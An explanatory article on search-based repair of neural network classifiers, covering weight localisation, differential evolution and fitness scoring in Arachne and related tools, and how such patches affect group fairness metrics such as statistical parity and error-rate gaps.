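# Search-based repair of deep neural networks and its effect on fairness between groups

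## What are neural network repair and group fairness?

Neural network repair corrects a trained network's mistakes by changing some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, without retraining it from scratch. In search-based repair, a program selects a small set of weights, tries many new values for them, and keeps those that correct more mistakes and make fewer right answers wrong. Group fairness is a family of statistical standards for comparing how a model treats groups of people, such as women and men, or applicants of different races. Repair can affect group fairness because changing weights to correct predictions for some people can make predictions wrong for others, who may belong to a different group.

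Much of the evidence comes from two papers. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents a search-based repair tool of the same name and tests it mostly on image classifiers. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) builds on Arachne's method to reduce gaps between groups.

### Classifiers, weights and training

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". A deep neural network does this with layers of simple units called neurons. The input layer holds the raw data, such as pixel values or an applicant's income and debts. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (called a bias, though it has nothing to do with unfairness), and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function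 replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer, and so on until the output layer, which converts the last set of numbers into a probability for each class. The network predicts the most probable class.

Even small networks have many weights. One that Sohn and colleagues repaired classifies 28 × 28 pixel pictures of clothing, using a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs, one per type of garment. It has 784 × 100 weights between the pixels and the hidden layer and 100 × 10 between the hidden layer and the outputs, or 79,400 in all, of which Arachne usually changes fewer than 30.

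Training sets the network's weights. The developer collects examples with known right answers, called labels, and measures the network's error on them with a loss function. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. If an applicant deserves approval and the network gives "approve" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

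The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. For example, if raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is about 2, and lowering the weight a little should reduce the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list, working from the output layer back to the input. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repair tools use the same gradients to help identify which weights to change.

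A network with a low loss on its training examples may still do poorly on new ones, so developers split their data. They use training data to set the weights, validation data to make choices such as when to stop training, and test data for the final measurement. Accuracy can be much lower on test data than on training data. In the Arachne experiments, a small image classifier got 90.74% of its training images right but only 72.49% of its test images.

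Repair requires a further split of the data, because a repair cannot be reliably evaluated on the inputs that guided it. In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues split the original test set in half. They used one half, which they call the validation set, to guide the repair and the other to evaluate the result. Openja and colleagues likewise keep a repair dataset separate from the test dataset and use neither for training.

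### The analogy with software repair

The idea of repair comes from software engineering, where researchers have built tools that fix programs automatically. Such a tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which fail. It looks for suspicious statements, those that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. Then it generates candidate edits, runs the tests on each, and keeps an edit that makes the failing tests pass while the other tests still pass.

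In neural network repair, weights take the place of program statements, labelled inputs take the place of tests, and a patch is a set of new weight values. Negative inputs, which the original network gets wrong, correspond to failing tests, and positive inputs, which it gets right, correspond to passing tests. A repair tool needs both kinds, because without positive inputs it could not detect the damage a patch does.

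Two ratios describe the outcome:

- repair rate = negative inputs that the patch corrects ÷ all negative inputs
- break rate = positive inputs that the patch spoils ÷ all positive inputs

The repair rate and the break rate have different denominators, so they are easy to misread side by side. For example, an invented lending model judges 1,000 loan applicants and gets 880 right, which gives it 120 negative inputs and 880 positive ones. A patch with a repair rate of 20% corrects the decisions for 24 applicants. If its break rate is 3%, it also introduces errors for about 26 applicants the model had judged correctly, so the model becomes slightly less accurate. For this model to gain accuracy, the repair rate must be more than seven times the break rate.

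The repair rate also depends on which mistakes the developer counts. Sohn and colleagues often restrict the negative inputs to one type of error, such as images of one class that the network misclassifies as another specific class. A high repair rate then shows success on that type of error but doesn't measure the network's other errors.

### Why patch a network instead of retraining it?

The standard response to a neural network's mistakes is to retrain it. Sohn and colleagues see two drawbacks in this. First, retraining typically requires many carefully prepared examples, which are expensive to produce. Second, retraining aims to improve overall accuracy, so the new network can score higher and still make the mistake that prompted the retraining. Their example is a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit. That error is far more dangerous than a mistake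 about parking, but both count equally in an accuracy figure. They add that some errors, such as gender bias in face classification, may deserve correction even if overall accuracy falls.

Openja and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness. Retraining changes the weights, but it doesn't target the ones that cause unfair decisions unless the developer writes a fairness objective into the training process. Retraining a large model also takes a lot of computation.

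These are good reasons to try repair, but they are weaker than they may seem. A repair tool cannot guarantee that the targeted error will go away either, because its search may fail or may find a patch that works only on the inputs that guided it. Repair also needs labelled data. Sohn and colleagues say that repairing their gender classifier required no additional data, but the images that guided the repair came from the held-out half of the test set, and somebody had to label them. A developer could also retrain with extra emphasis on the most serious errors, which would answer part of the objection. Repair still has the advantage of aiming directly at a chosen error, and it can work from a modest number of examples. Sohn and colleagues offer it as a complement to training and do not expect it to help a network whose architecture is wrong for the task.

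### Does a misbehaving network contain a fault?

The term "software repair" implies that errors come from identifiable faults, which may not be true of neural networks. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can in principle find the wrong line and say what it should have been. Developers can make similar mistakes with a network, such as choosing an unsuitable type of layer. But a classifier with 88% accuracy gets 12% of its inputs wrong as a normal result of learning from limited data, and nobody can pick out one of its weights and say what value it should have had.

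Sohn and colleagues raise this question but leave it open, using the word "fault" for convenience. Their experiments show how hard it is to identify a fault. To test whether Arachne can find a responsible weight, they first had to create one by adding random noise to a single weight until the change affected at least 0.1% of the test inputs. Errors that arise naturally have no known responsible weight to check the tool against, so the team judged those repairs only by their results.

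Openja and colleagues make a stronger claim, writing of a "bias bug" embedded in the weights and of neurons responsible for unfair behaviour. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to link high-level features to specific weights, and any one prediction depends on many weights together. A successful patch shows that changing certain weights alters the behaviour, but not that those weights caused it, since changing other weights might have had the same effect.

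### Measuring fairness between groups

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, and most belong to one of two families. Individual fairness requires that a model treat similar people similarly, so two applicants with the same income, debts and credit history should get the same answer whatever their gender. Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the approval rate, be equal across groups. A lender can satisfy group fairness without satisfying individual fairness. If it approved half of the women and half of the men at random, the approval rates would be equal, but identical applicants could get different answers.

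Openja and colleagues measure group fairness by comparing two groups that differ in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. The disadvantaged group is the one the model treats worse on the chosen measure, and the other is the advantaged group (they call them "deprived" and "favored"). A gap can arise even if the model does not receive the protected attribute as an input, because other features can correlate with it, sometimes in ways that people cannot detect. They give the example of a network that identifies gender from retinal images, which people cannot do.

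The lending model can illustrate all the measures. Of its 1,000 applicants, 800 belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority group. Half of the applicants in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 360 | 80 |
| Qualified, refused | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified, approved | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified, refused | 360 | 80 |

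"Positive" has two meanings here. A positive input is one the model gets right, such as an unqualified applicant whom it refuses. In the error rates below, a positive prediction is a favourable one, meaning an approval.

**Statistical parity difference (SPD)** is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. In symbols,

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s₀) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s₁),

where Ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable prediction, S for the protected attribute, s₀ for the disadvantaged group and s₁ for the advantaged one. The model approves 100 of 200 minority applicants and 400 of 800 majority applicants. Both rates are 50%, so the SPD is 0, which is parity. In other models the sign of the SPD indicates which group has the higher rate, and its absolute value gives the size of the gap.

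**Disparate impact (DI)** is the ratio of the same two rates. Here it is 50% ÷ 50% = 1, which again means parity. Researchers often report its distance from 1, so that 0 means no gap, as with the other measures. When approvals are rare, the difference can be small even though the ratio is far from 1. If a lender approved 2% of one group and 1% of another, the SPD would be one percentage point, while the DI would be 0.5.

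A common threshold for DI is 0.8, known as the 80% or four-fifths rule. It comes from US guidelines on employee selection that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the majority's approval rate is 50%, the lending model would fall below this threshold if it approved fewer than 80 of the 200 minority applicants. The guidelines don't make 80% a strict cutoff, though Openja and colleagues describe it as a requirement. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule was written for employment, but fairness researchers also use the figure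 in other settings. Its legal standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the guidelines unconstitutional though still in effect, and the EEOC plans to rescind them. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), this would leave disparate-impact liability under Title VII itself in place.

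SPD and DI use only the model's predictions, so an auditor can compute them without knowing who was qualified. This helps in lending, where nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But SPD and DI don't show whether the model approved the right people, so an auditor needs error rates to check that.

**The true-positive-rate gap** is the difference between the groups' approval rates among qualified applicants. The model approves 360 of 400 qualified majority applicants (90%) and 80 of 100 qualified minority applicants (80%), so the gap is 10 percentage points. The model therefore wrongly rejects 20% of qualified minority applicants, twice the 10% rate for qualified majority applicants.

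**The false-positive-rate gap** is the same comparison among unqualified applicants. The model approves 40 of 400 in the majority (10%) and 20 of 100 in the minority (20%), so this gap is also 10 points. Which group it harms is less obvious, because an unqualified applicant who gets a loan has received the favourable decision but may well default.

Even this very simple model is perfectly fair by SPD and DI but unfair by both error rates. SPD and DI show no difference because the two kinds of error cancel out within each group. In the minority, 20 applicants who deserved a loan didn't get one, and 20 who didn't deserve one did. The majority has 40 errors of each kind but four times as many people, so its error rates are lower.

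A model satisfies equalised odds when both error-rate gaps are zero. The names used in the literature can be misleading. Openja and colleagues use the label EOD, for equality of opportunity or equalised odds, for a measure that compares only true-positive rates, and FPR for the comparison of false-positive rates. Their formula for full equalised odds also omits the condition on the true label, which turns it into statistical parity. The lending model would therefore satisfy the printed formula but not the standard their text describes.

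**The accuracy gap** is the difference between the groups' shares of correct predictions. The model classifies 720 of 800 majority applicants correctly, or 90%, and 160 of 200 minority applicants, or 80%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The minority makes up a fifth of the applicants but a third of the negative inputs, 40 out of 120. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies weighted by group size, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%, so it is much closer to the majority's accuracy.

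## How do repair tools find the weights to change?

A repair tool first picks out a few weights to change, a step called localisation, and then searches for new values for them. Without localisation, a search on even the small clothing classifier described above would have to try combinations of 79,400 weights and run each candidate network on the inputs that guide the repair. Arachne's search is much smaller. Sohn and colleagues set it to hold 100 candidate patches at a time, following earlier advice that this is enough when there are fewer than 30 numbers to adjust.

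Arachne measures how much each weight contributes to the network's mistakes. The methods software debugging tools use to find suspicious statements don't directly work on networks, because an ordinary program runs only some of its statements on a given input, while a network uses almost all of its weights. Spectrum-based methods stay closer to software debugging and count how often each neuron is active when the network is wrong.

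### Arachne's first method

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, considered only the weights that feed the output layer. In their clothing classifier, 2,560 weights connected the last 256 neurons to the ten outputs. In their traffic-sign classifier, about 176,000 weights connected 4,096 neurons to 43 outputs, so they still had to narrow the choice.

Arachne next computes the gradient loss of each remaining weight, meaning the gradient of the loss on the negative inputs. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a weight in the last layer is the output of the neuron where the weight starts, multiplied by the error in the probability of the class where it ends. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat, giving "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2, and one neuron in the previous layer outputs 2. The gradient is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for the weight from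 that neuron to "dog" and 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6 for the weight to "cat", so lowering the first weight or raising the second would reduce the loss.

Arachne sorts the weights by gradient loss and keeps the top 20 for each negative input, so five mistakes give 100 weights. For each of these it computes the forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributes to the network's output. In this version, that is the neuron's output times the weight. If a neuron outputs 2 and its weight to "dog" is 0.5, the weight adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the score for "dog". The two measures can disagree, because a weight close to zero may have a large gradient but contribute almost nothing to the current output. A weight may also contribute a lot to the output but have nothing to do with the mistake.

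Arachne measures each weight's gradient loss and forward impact, then keeps the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both measures. Because it doesn't combine the measures into one score, the developer doesn't have to decide how much gradient loss is worth a given amount of forward impact. The developer also doesn't set the number of weights in advance. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne five negative inputs, the front held between four and six weights on average.

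### Adding the positive inputs

A weight that matters for the network's mistakes may matter just as much for its right answers, and changing it could then do a lot of damage. The 2019 method ignores this until the search begins. In the 2022 version, Sohn and colleagues brought positive inputs into localisation as well. Arachne draws a random sample of positive inputs, as many as there are negative ones, and computes gradient loss and forward impact on both sets. For each of the two measures it then takes the ratio

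score = value on negative inputs ÷ (1 + value on positive inputs).

The new pseudocode also runs over all the weights in the network. (Openja and colleagues describe Arachne as restricted to the last layer, which fits the 2019 version.) A weight in an earlier layer affects the output only through the layers after it, so forward impact needed a new formula. For the weight wᵢⱼ, which runs from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, it is

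forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂o′ⱼ.

Here oᵢ is the average output of neuron i on the chosen inputs, so oᵢwᵢⱼ is the average amount that this weight passes to neuron j. The denominator is the total that all the neurons in the earlier layer pass to j, so the fraction is this weight's share of that total. The last factor is the rate at which the network's final output O changes with o′ⱼ, the output of neuron j. If a weight supplies 60% of what neuron j receives, and the final output rises by 0.5 for each unit rise in j's output, the forward impact is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

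A weight's "share" can be negative or exceed 100%, because weights can be negative and their contributions can cancel. If three weights pass 3, −2 and −0.5 to a neuron, the total is 0.5 and the first weight's share is 600%. The pseudocode takes the absolute value of the gradient loss but not of the forward impact, so as printed it would rank a weight with a strongly negative impact below one with no impact.

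The following table works through the whole method for five weights with invented scores.

| Weight | Gradient loss, negative / positive inputs | Ratio | Forward impact, negative / positive inputs | Ratio | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 / 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| B | 6.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.50 | yes |
| C | 8.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.40 | no |
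| D | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.96 / 0.20 | 0.80 | yes |
| E | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.60 | no |

The search would adjust weights A, B and D, because no other weight is higher than any of them on both ratios. A has the highest gradient-loss ratio and D has the highest forward-impact ratio. B has a higher forward-impact ratio than A and a higher gradient-loss ratio than D. The search would leave out C and E, because B is higher than C on both ratios and D is higher than E on both.

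Including the positive inputs changes which weights are on the front. On negative inputs alone, C has the largest gradient loss of the five and would be on the front, while A would not, because B beats it on both measures. With the positive inputs included, C is off the front because the network's right answers are also sensitive to it.

How much the positive inputs matter depends on the size of their gradient loss, because Sohn and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that loss is 0.01, the score on negative inputs is divided by 1.01 and barely changes. Gradients are often small on inputs that a network classifies correctly and confidently, so the protection may be weaker than the formula suggests.

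When the negative inputs include different types of mistake, Arachne can give a low score to a weight that matters to more than one of them. It combines the gradients for the individual inputs before taking the absolute value, so if raising a weight would help correct one mistake and lowering it would help correct another, their gradients partly cancel.

### Does localisation help?

In the 2019 experiments, Sohn and colleagues used networks they had deliberately undertrained, with about 85% to 87% accuracy on the training images. The images came from Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles). In each of 30 runs per dataset, Arachne tried to repair one randomly chosen mistake. With full localisation, it succeeded in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST, 63% on GTSRB and 37% on CIFAR-10. Choosing weights by gradient loss alone lowered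 the success rate to 33% on GTSRB and 23% on CIFAR-10. Changing randomly chosen last-layer weights never repaired the mistake on any dataset.

This comparison favours full localisation, because the two simpler methods picked only as many weights as there were negative inputs. That could mean a single weight, while a Pareto front can contain several. Some of full localisation's advantage may come from having more weights to adjust. Changing fewer weights may also have limited the damage done by the simpler methods. Average accuracy after repair was higher with gradient loss alone than with full localisation, by at most 0.15 percentage points.

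The team also checked whether Arachne chose the same weights repeatedly. For the most common type of CIFAR-10 mistake, cats classified as dogs, it chose 5.4 weights per run on average. Over 30 runs, these roughly 163 choices covered only 86 different weights. When the negative inputs were five random mistakes, about 168 choices covered 145 different weights. Localisation is thus fairly consistent for one type of mistake, which is some evidence that it responds to the mistake. However, similar pictures also produce similar activity in the network, so Arachne could choose the same weights repeatedly even if they are not the best ones to change.

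The 2022 version adds the planted-fault test mentioned earlier, which checks whether localisation finds the right weight. Sohn and colleagues altered a single weight with random noise, ranked the weights by suspicion, and recorded the altered weight's rank. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

They report the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. With only one faulty weight, the AUC is the share of the other weights that rank below it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

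| Dataset | Test inputs affected (average) | Full localisation | Gradient loss alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| GTSRB | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Gradient loss alone worked almost as well as the full method when the altered weight affected many inputs. It did clearly worse on Fashion-MNIST, where the altered weight affected few inputs. Sohn and colleagues consider Fashion-MNIST the more realistic case because natural mistakes involve many weights, each with only a small effect.

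If the ranking covers all 79,400 weights in the network, an AUC of 0.9945 means that about 440 weights came ahead of the faulty one on average. Gradient loss alone would put about 6,000 ahead of it. The method is very good at ruling out most of the network, but Arachne changes only about eight weights there, and this result doesn't show that the faulty weight is usually among them.

The choice of faults also made the task somewhat easier, because the team planted them only in weights with an above-average gradient to the final output, and forward impact includes a gradient of that kind. A natural mistake may also have no single weight responsible for it.

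The 2022 paper therefore includes a test on natural mistakes. All three methods changed the same number of weights (12 for CIFAR-10, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 14 for GTSRB), which makes the comparison much fairer than in 2019. In each of 30 runs, Arachne tried to repair a random tenth of the network's mistakes on test images. The repair rates were measured on the same images that guided the repair.

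| Dataset | Choice of weights | Repair rate | Break rate | Change in number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full localisation | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| | Gradient loss alone | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full localisation | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| | Gradient loss alone | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
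| GTSRB | Full localisation | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| | Gradient loss alone | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

(The paper's text gives the first break rate as 0.31%, but only 3.1% is consistent with the net loss of 14 correct answers.)

Choosing weights by gradient loss alone repaired more mistakes than full localisation on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but it also broke more correct answers. The difference was large only on CIFAR-10. Sohn and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that gradient loss picks some weights with little forward impact. The search would then have to change those weights drastically to correct anything, which would disturb the results for other inputs.

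Localisation helps the search repair more of the chosen mistakes, but choosing weights at random still repaired more than half as many on Fashion-MNIST as full localisation did. On two of the three datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, random choice also left the network slightly more accurate overall.

### Counting active neurons

Spectrum-based localisation ranks neurons instead of individual weights. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapted the method from software debugging to neural networks. It treats a neuron as active on an input if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold. It counts how often each neuron is active and inactive, separately for inputs the network gets wrong and inputs it gets right. These four counts are the neuron's "hit spectrum". A neuron is suspicious if it tends to be active when the network is wrong and inactive when the network is right.

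Eniser and colleagues took three formulas for suspicion from software debugging:

- Tarantula = share of wrong answers on which the neuron is active ÷ (that share + share of right answers on which it is active)
- Ochiai = wrong answers with the neuron active ÷ √(all wrong answers × all answers with the neuron active)
- D* = (wrong answers with the neuron active)³ ÷ (right answers with it active + wrong answers with it inactive)

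The exponent in D* can vary, but 3 is a common choice. The formulas can disagree about which neuron is more suspicious. Suppose that the lending model from the previous section, with its 120 wrong decisions and 880 right ones, contains these two neurons:

| Neuron | Active on wrong decisions | Active on right decisions | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 of 120 | 176 of 880 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 3,539 |
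| Q | 60 of 120 | 44 of 880 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 2,077 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank Q first because it is rarely active on right decisions, while D* ranks P first because it is active on more of the wrong ones.

DeepFault used suspicious neurons to create new test images, not to repair the network. *Multi-Objective White-Box Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Network Model Enhancement* (2023) introduced MOON, which uses suspicious neurons to choose which unlabelled inputs to label for retraining. Openja and colleagues turned MOON into a repair method by combining its localisation with their own search, so that they could compare it with FairFLRep. They scored neurons with D* and selected the most suspicious 15%. In a layer of 512 neurons, that would be 77 neurons, each with a weight to every output. Arachne's 2022 version chose about 12 weights in a CIFAR-10 network with a layer of that size.

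The results also depend on how high a neuron's output must be for it to count as active. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 ignores that some neurons normally have much higher outputs than others. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which extends MOON, gives each neuron its own threshold. The method splits the range of the neuron's outputs on the training data into 1,000 intervals, then sets the threshold to the average midpoint of the 100 intervals that contain the most outputs.

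Guo and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the suspicious neurons' weights, which should lower the error rate if those neurons cause mistakes. They used a small digit classifier and a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% images altered to fool the network. With individual thresholds, reversing the weights of the top 10% of neurons in the layer before the output cut the error rate from 21.08% to 19.71%. With DeepFault's fixed threshold, it fell to 20.16%, so the individual thresholds helped a little. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the same test with individual thresholds lowered the error rate by only 0.09 percentage points.

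Reversing more neurons soon made the results worse, and at 60% the digit classifier's error rate was 72.57%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to neurons that contribute to mistakes but also help to classify other inputs correctly. They compared their ranking with two other localisation methods but not with randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the small improvement came from finding the right neurons.

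Openja and colleagues criticise MOON for relying on correlations, which may not reveal what causes a mistake. For example, a neuron that responds to dark backgrounds might be active on most misclassified images just because dark images are hard to classify. Gradients are better here because they measure the effect of changing a weight, but only for a tiny change to one weight. Arachne's search makes larger changes to several weights together. Some other repair tools look for causes more directly by intervening on neurons and observing the result.

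A more recent tool, NSRepair, takes better account of how neurons work together. *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search* describes how it scores neurons by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order in which neurons could join the network one at a time. A neuron that matters only in combination with another can therefore still get a high score. Computing these values exactly is impractical for a large network because there are too many possible orders.

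### Localisation and groups

Neither Arachne's scores nor the spectrum formulas depend on which group an input comes from. They separate the inputs the model got right from those it got wrong, and count every input within each set equally. Larger groups therefore tend to have more influence on which weights a tool selects. In the lending model, the majority accounts for 80 of the 120 negative inputs even though its error rate is half the minority's. If Arachne took 120 of the 880 positive inputs at random, about 98 would come from the majority and 22 from the minority.

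Averaging over all the positive inputs weakens the protection they give to the minority. For example, a weight might have a gradient loss of 5 on the minority's positive inputs and 0 on the majority's. If the average over all the positive inputs is about 0.9, Arachne divides the weight's score on negative inputs by 1.9. If it used only the minority's positive inputs, it would divide by 6. With the smaller divisor, the weight could easily end up on the Pareto front even though the model's correct decisions about minority applicants depend heavily on it.

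A developer can make a repair tool account for groups by choosing which inputs to give it. When Openja and colleagues compared Arachne with FairFLRep, they gave Arachne only the disadvantaged group's mistakes as negative inputs. This directs localisation towards weights that matter for those mistakes, without changing the formulas. FairFLRep also changes the formulas, so that they score each group's inputs separately.

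## How do they choose new weights, and what do the changes break?

Arachne represents a patch as a list of numbers, one for each weight that localisation selected. It applies each candidate patch to the network, runs the network on the negative and positive inputs, and scores the result. It then uses the scores to choose the next candidates.

Sohn and colleagues draw each starting weight in the search at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the trained weights in that layer. The candidates therefore begin in a plausible range, but they need not include the network's trained weights, so the best patch is not guaranteed to score higher than the original network.

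Arachne improves its 100 candidates over at most 100 rounds, called generations, and stops early if ten pass without a better patch. A full search therefore tests about 10,000 patches. To repair the small CIFAR-10 classifier's most common mistake, Arachne ran each patch on about 3,700 images, or up to 37 million predictions in a full search. Repair is still quick compared with training, and took between two and seven minutes on three larger CIFAR-10 networks.

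### Particle swarm optimisation

The 2019 version of Arachne used particle swarm optimisation, which treats each candidate as a particle moving through the space of possible weight values. Each particle has a position (its current weight values) and a velocity (how much those values change per step). At every step, the algorithm pulls the particle towards the best position it has found so far and towards the best position any particle has found:

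new velocity = χ × [old velocity + r₁ × (own best − position) + r₂ × (swarm's best − position)]

new position = position + new velocity

Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 4.1, drawn anew for each weight. The constant χ, about 0.73 with these settings, damps the movement so that the swarm gradually settles. Sohn and colleagues also limited the velocity based on the range of the layer's trained weights.

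### Differential evolution

The 2022 version uses differential evolution instead. For each candidate X, the algorithm picks three other candidates at random, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and builds a trial patch V. For weight number i, the trial value is

vᵢ = x₁ᵢ + F × (x₂ᵢ − x₃ᵢ),

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1, drawn once per generation. The algorithm applies this formula to each weight with a probability of 0.7, and to at least one weight in every trial. The other weights keep their values from X. If V scores at least as high as X, it takes X's place.

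The following step uses F = 0.5 and invented values for A, B and D, the three weights that localisation selected in the earlier example. The random draw leaves D unchanged.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current candidate X | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| X₁ | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| X₂ | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| X₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Trial patch V | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

For A, the calculation is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.50. For B, it is −0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.20 − 0.20) = −0.30.

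Because the step depends on the difference between two candidates, its size adjusts itself. Early in the search the candidates are far apart and the steps are large. As the candidates converge, the steps shrink and the search becomes finer. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign where the difference should be, but its equation and text are correct.)

Neither algorithm needs gradients at this stage, so the score can include things that gradient descent can't handle directly, such as the number of correct answers. Sohn and colleagues chose differential evolution because it has a reputation for speed and accuracy on problems with continuous values. They didn't compare it with particle swarm optimisation in their experiments, so it is unclear how much the switch helped.

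### Scoring a patch

The fitness function decides what counts as a better patch. In the 2022 version, each input gets a score of its own:

- 1 if the patched network classifies the input correctly
- 1 ÷ (loss + 1) if it does not

The fitness of a patch is then

fitness = sum of scores on positive inputs + α × sum of scores on negative inputs.

The score for wrong answers helps guide the search before any prediction changes. Suppose the lending model gives a qualified applicant a 0.30 probability of "approve". The loss is 1.20 and the score is 0.45. A patch that raises the probability to 0.45 leaves the decision wrong but raises the score to 0.56. Once the probability passes 0.5, the decision is right and the score jumps to 1.

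Correct answers all score 1, however confident the network is. The 2019 function had no such cap and combined the numbers of corrected and preserved answers with the average losses, so a patch could gain fitness by making the network more confident in answers it already had right. Sohn and colleagues introduced the cap to stop the search from raising fitness this way while leaving mistakes uncorrected.

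The factor α (alpha) sets how much a correction counts relative to a break. At the default of 10, a patch can gain fitness while making the network much less accurate. For example, suppose a patch for the lending model corrects 24 of the 120 wrong decisions but breaks 100 of the 880 right ones, and for simplicity that every wrong decision scores 0.5. The original model's fitness is 880 + 10 × 60 = 1,480 and the patched model's is 830 + 10 × 72 = 1,550, so the search would rank the patch higher even though accuracy falls from 88% to 80.4%. With α = 1, the original would rank higher, at 940 to 902.

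Sohn and colleagues tested the effect of α on the most common mistake on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, this was classifying cats as dogs. With α = 10, accuracy on unseen pictures of cats rose by 40 percentage points, but accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, the changes were only about 6 and 4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, where the network often mistook shirts for T-shirts, α = 10 raised accuracy on shirts by 19 points and lowered it on T-shirts by 24. With α = 1, both moved by less than a point. The traffic-sign network showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

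Raising alpha therefore corrects more of the chosen mistakes, but most of the resulting harm falls on the other class involved in the confusion. The right setting varies, and by trial the team settled on 2 for their gender classifier and 1 for a text classifier. They suspect that a high alpha leads to overfitting when a network has only two or three classes, and many decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, have only two outcomes.

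### What patches correct and spoil

The 2019 experiments had already shown the same trade-off between classes. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne five pictures of cats that a CIFAR-10 network had classified as dogs, and 200 pictures it had classified correctly. Averaged over 30 runs, the patches reduced the number of cats classified as dogs by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data, but they also made the network classify more dogs as cats. For comparison, the team trained the network further on the same 205 pictures. The table gives the average number of test pictures that each method corrected and broke.

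| True class | Arachne: corrected / broken | Further training: corrected / broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 / 6 | 200 / 4 |
| Dog | 13 / 51 | 33 / 92 |
| Other eight classes | 3 / 41 | 316 / 356 |
| All | 106 / 98 | 549 / 452 |

Further training corrected more cats than Arachne did and produced a larger net gain in correctly classified pictures, 97 against 8. But it also changed hundreds of predictions unrelated to cats or dogs. Arachne does less damage outside the targeted pair, which a developer who has already checked the network's behaviour on other classes may value more than a small gain in accuracy. The team acknowledge that the comparison is limited because they used a very simple form of retraining.

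The positive inputs understated the damage. In 80% of the runs, the patch corrected at least one of the five mistakes and broke none of the 200 correct answers that guided the search. Yet the patches made the network misclassify an average of 98 test pictures that it had classified correctly before, or 1.4% of them. At that rate, about three of the 200 answers should have broken. The search had selected patches that kept those 200 correct, so they are weak evidence of how a patch affects other pictures. The 2022 version scores patches on all the available positive inputs, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

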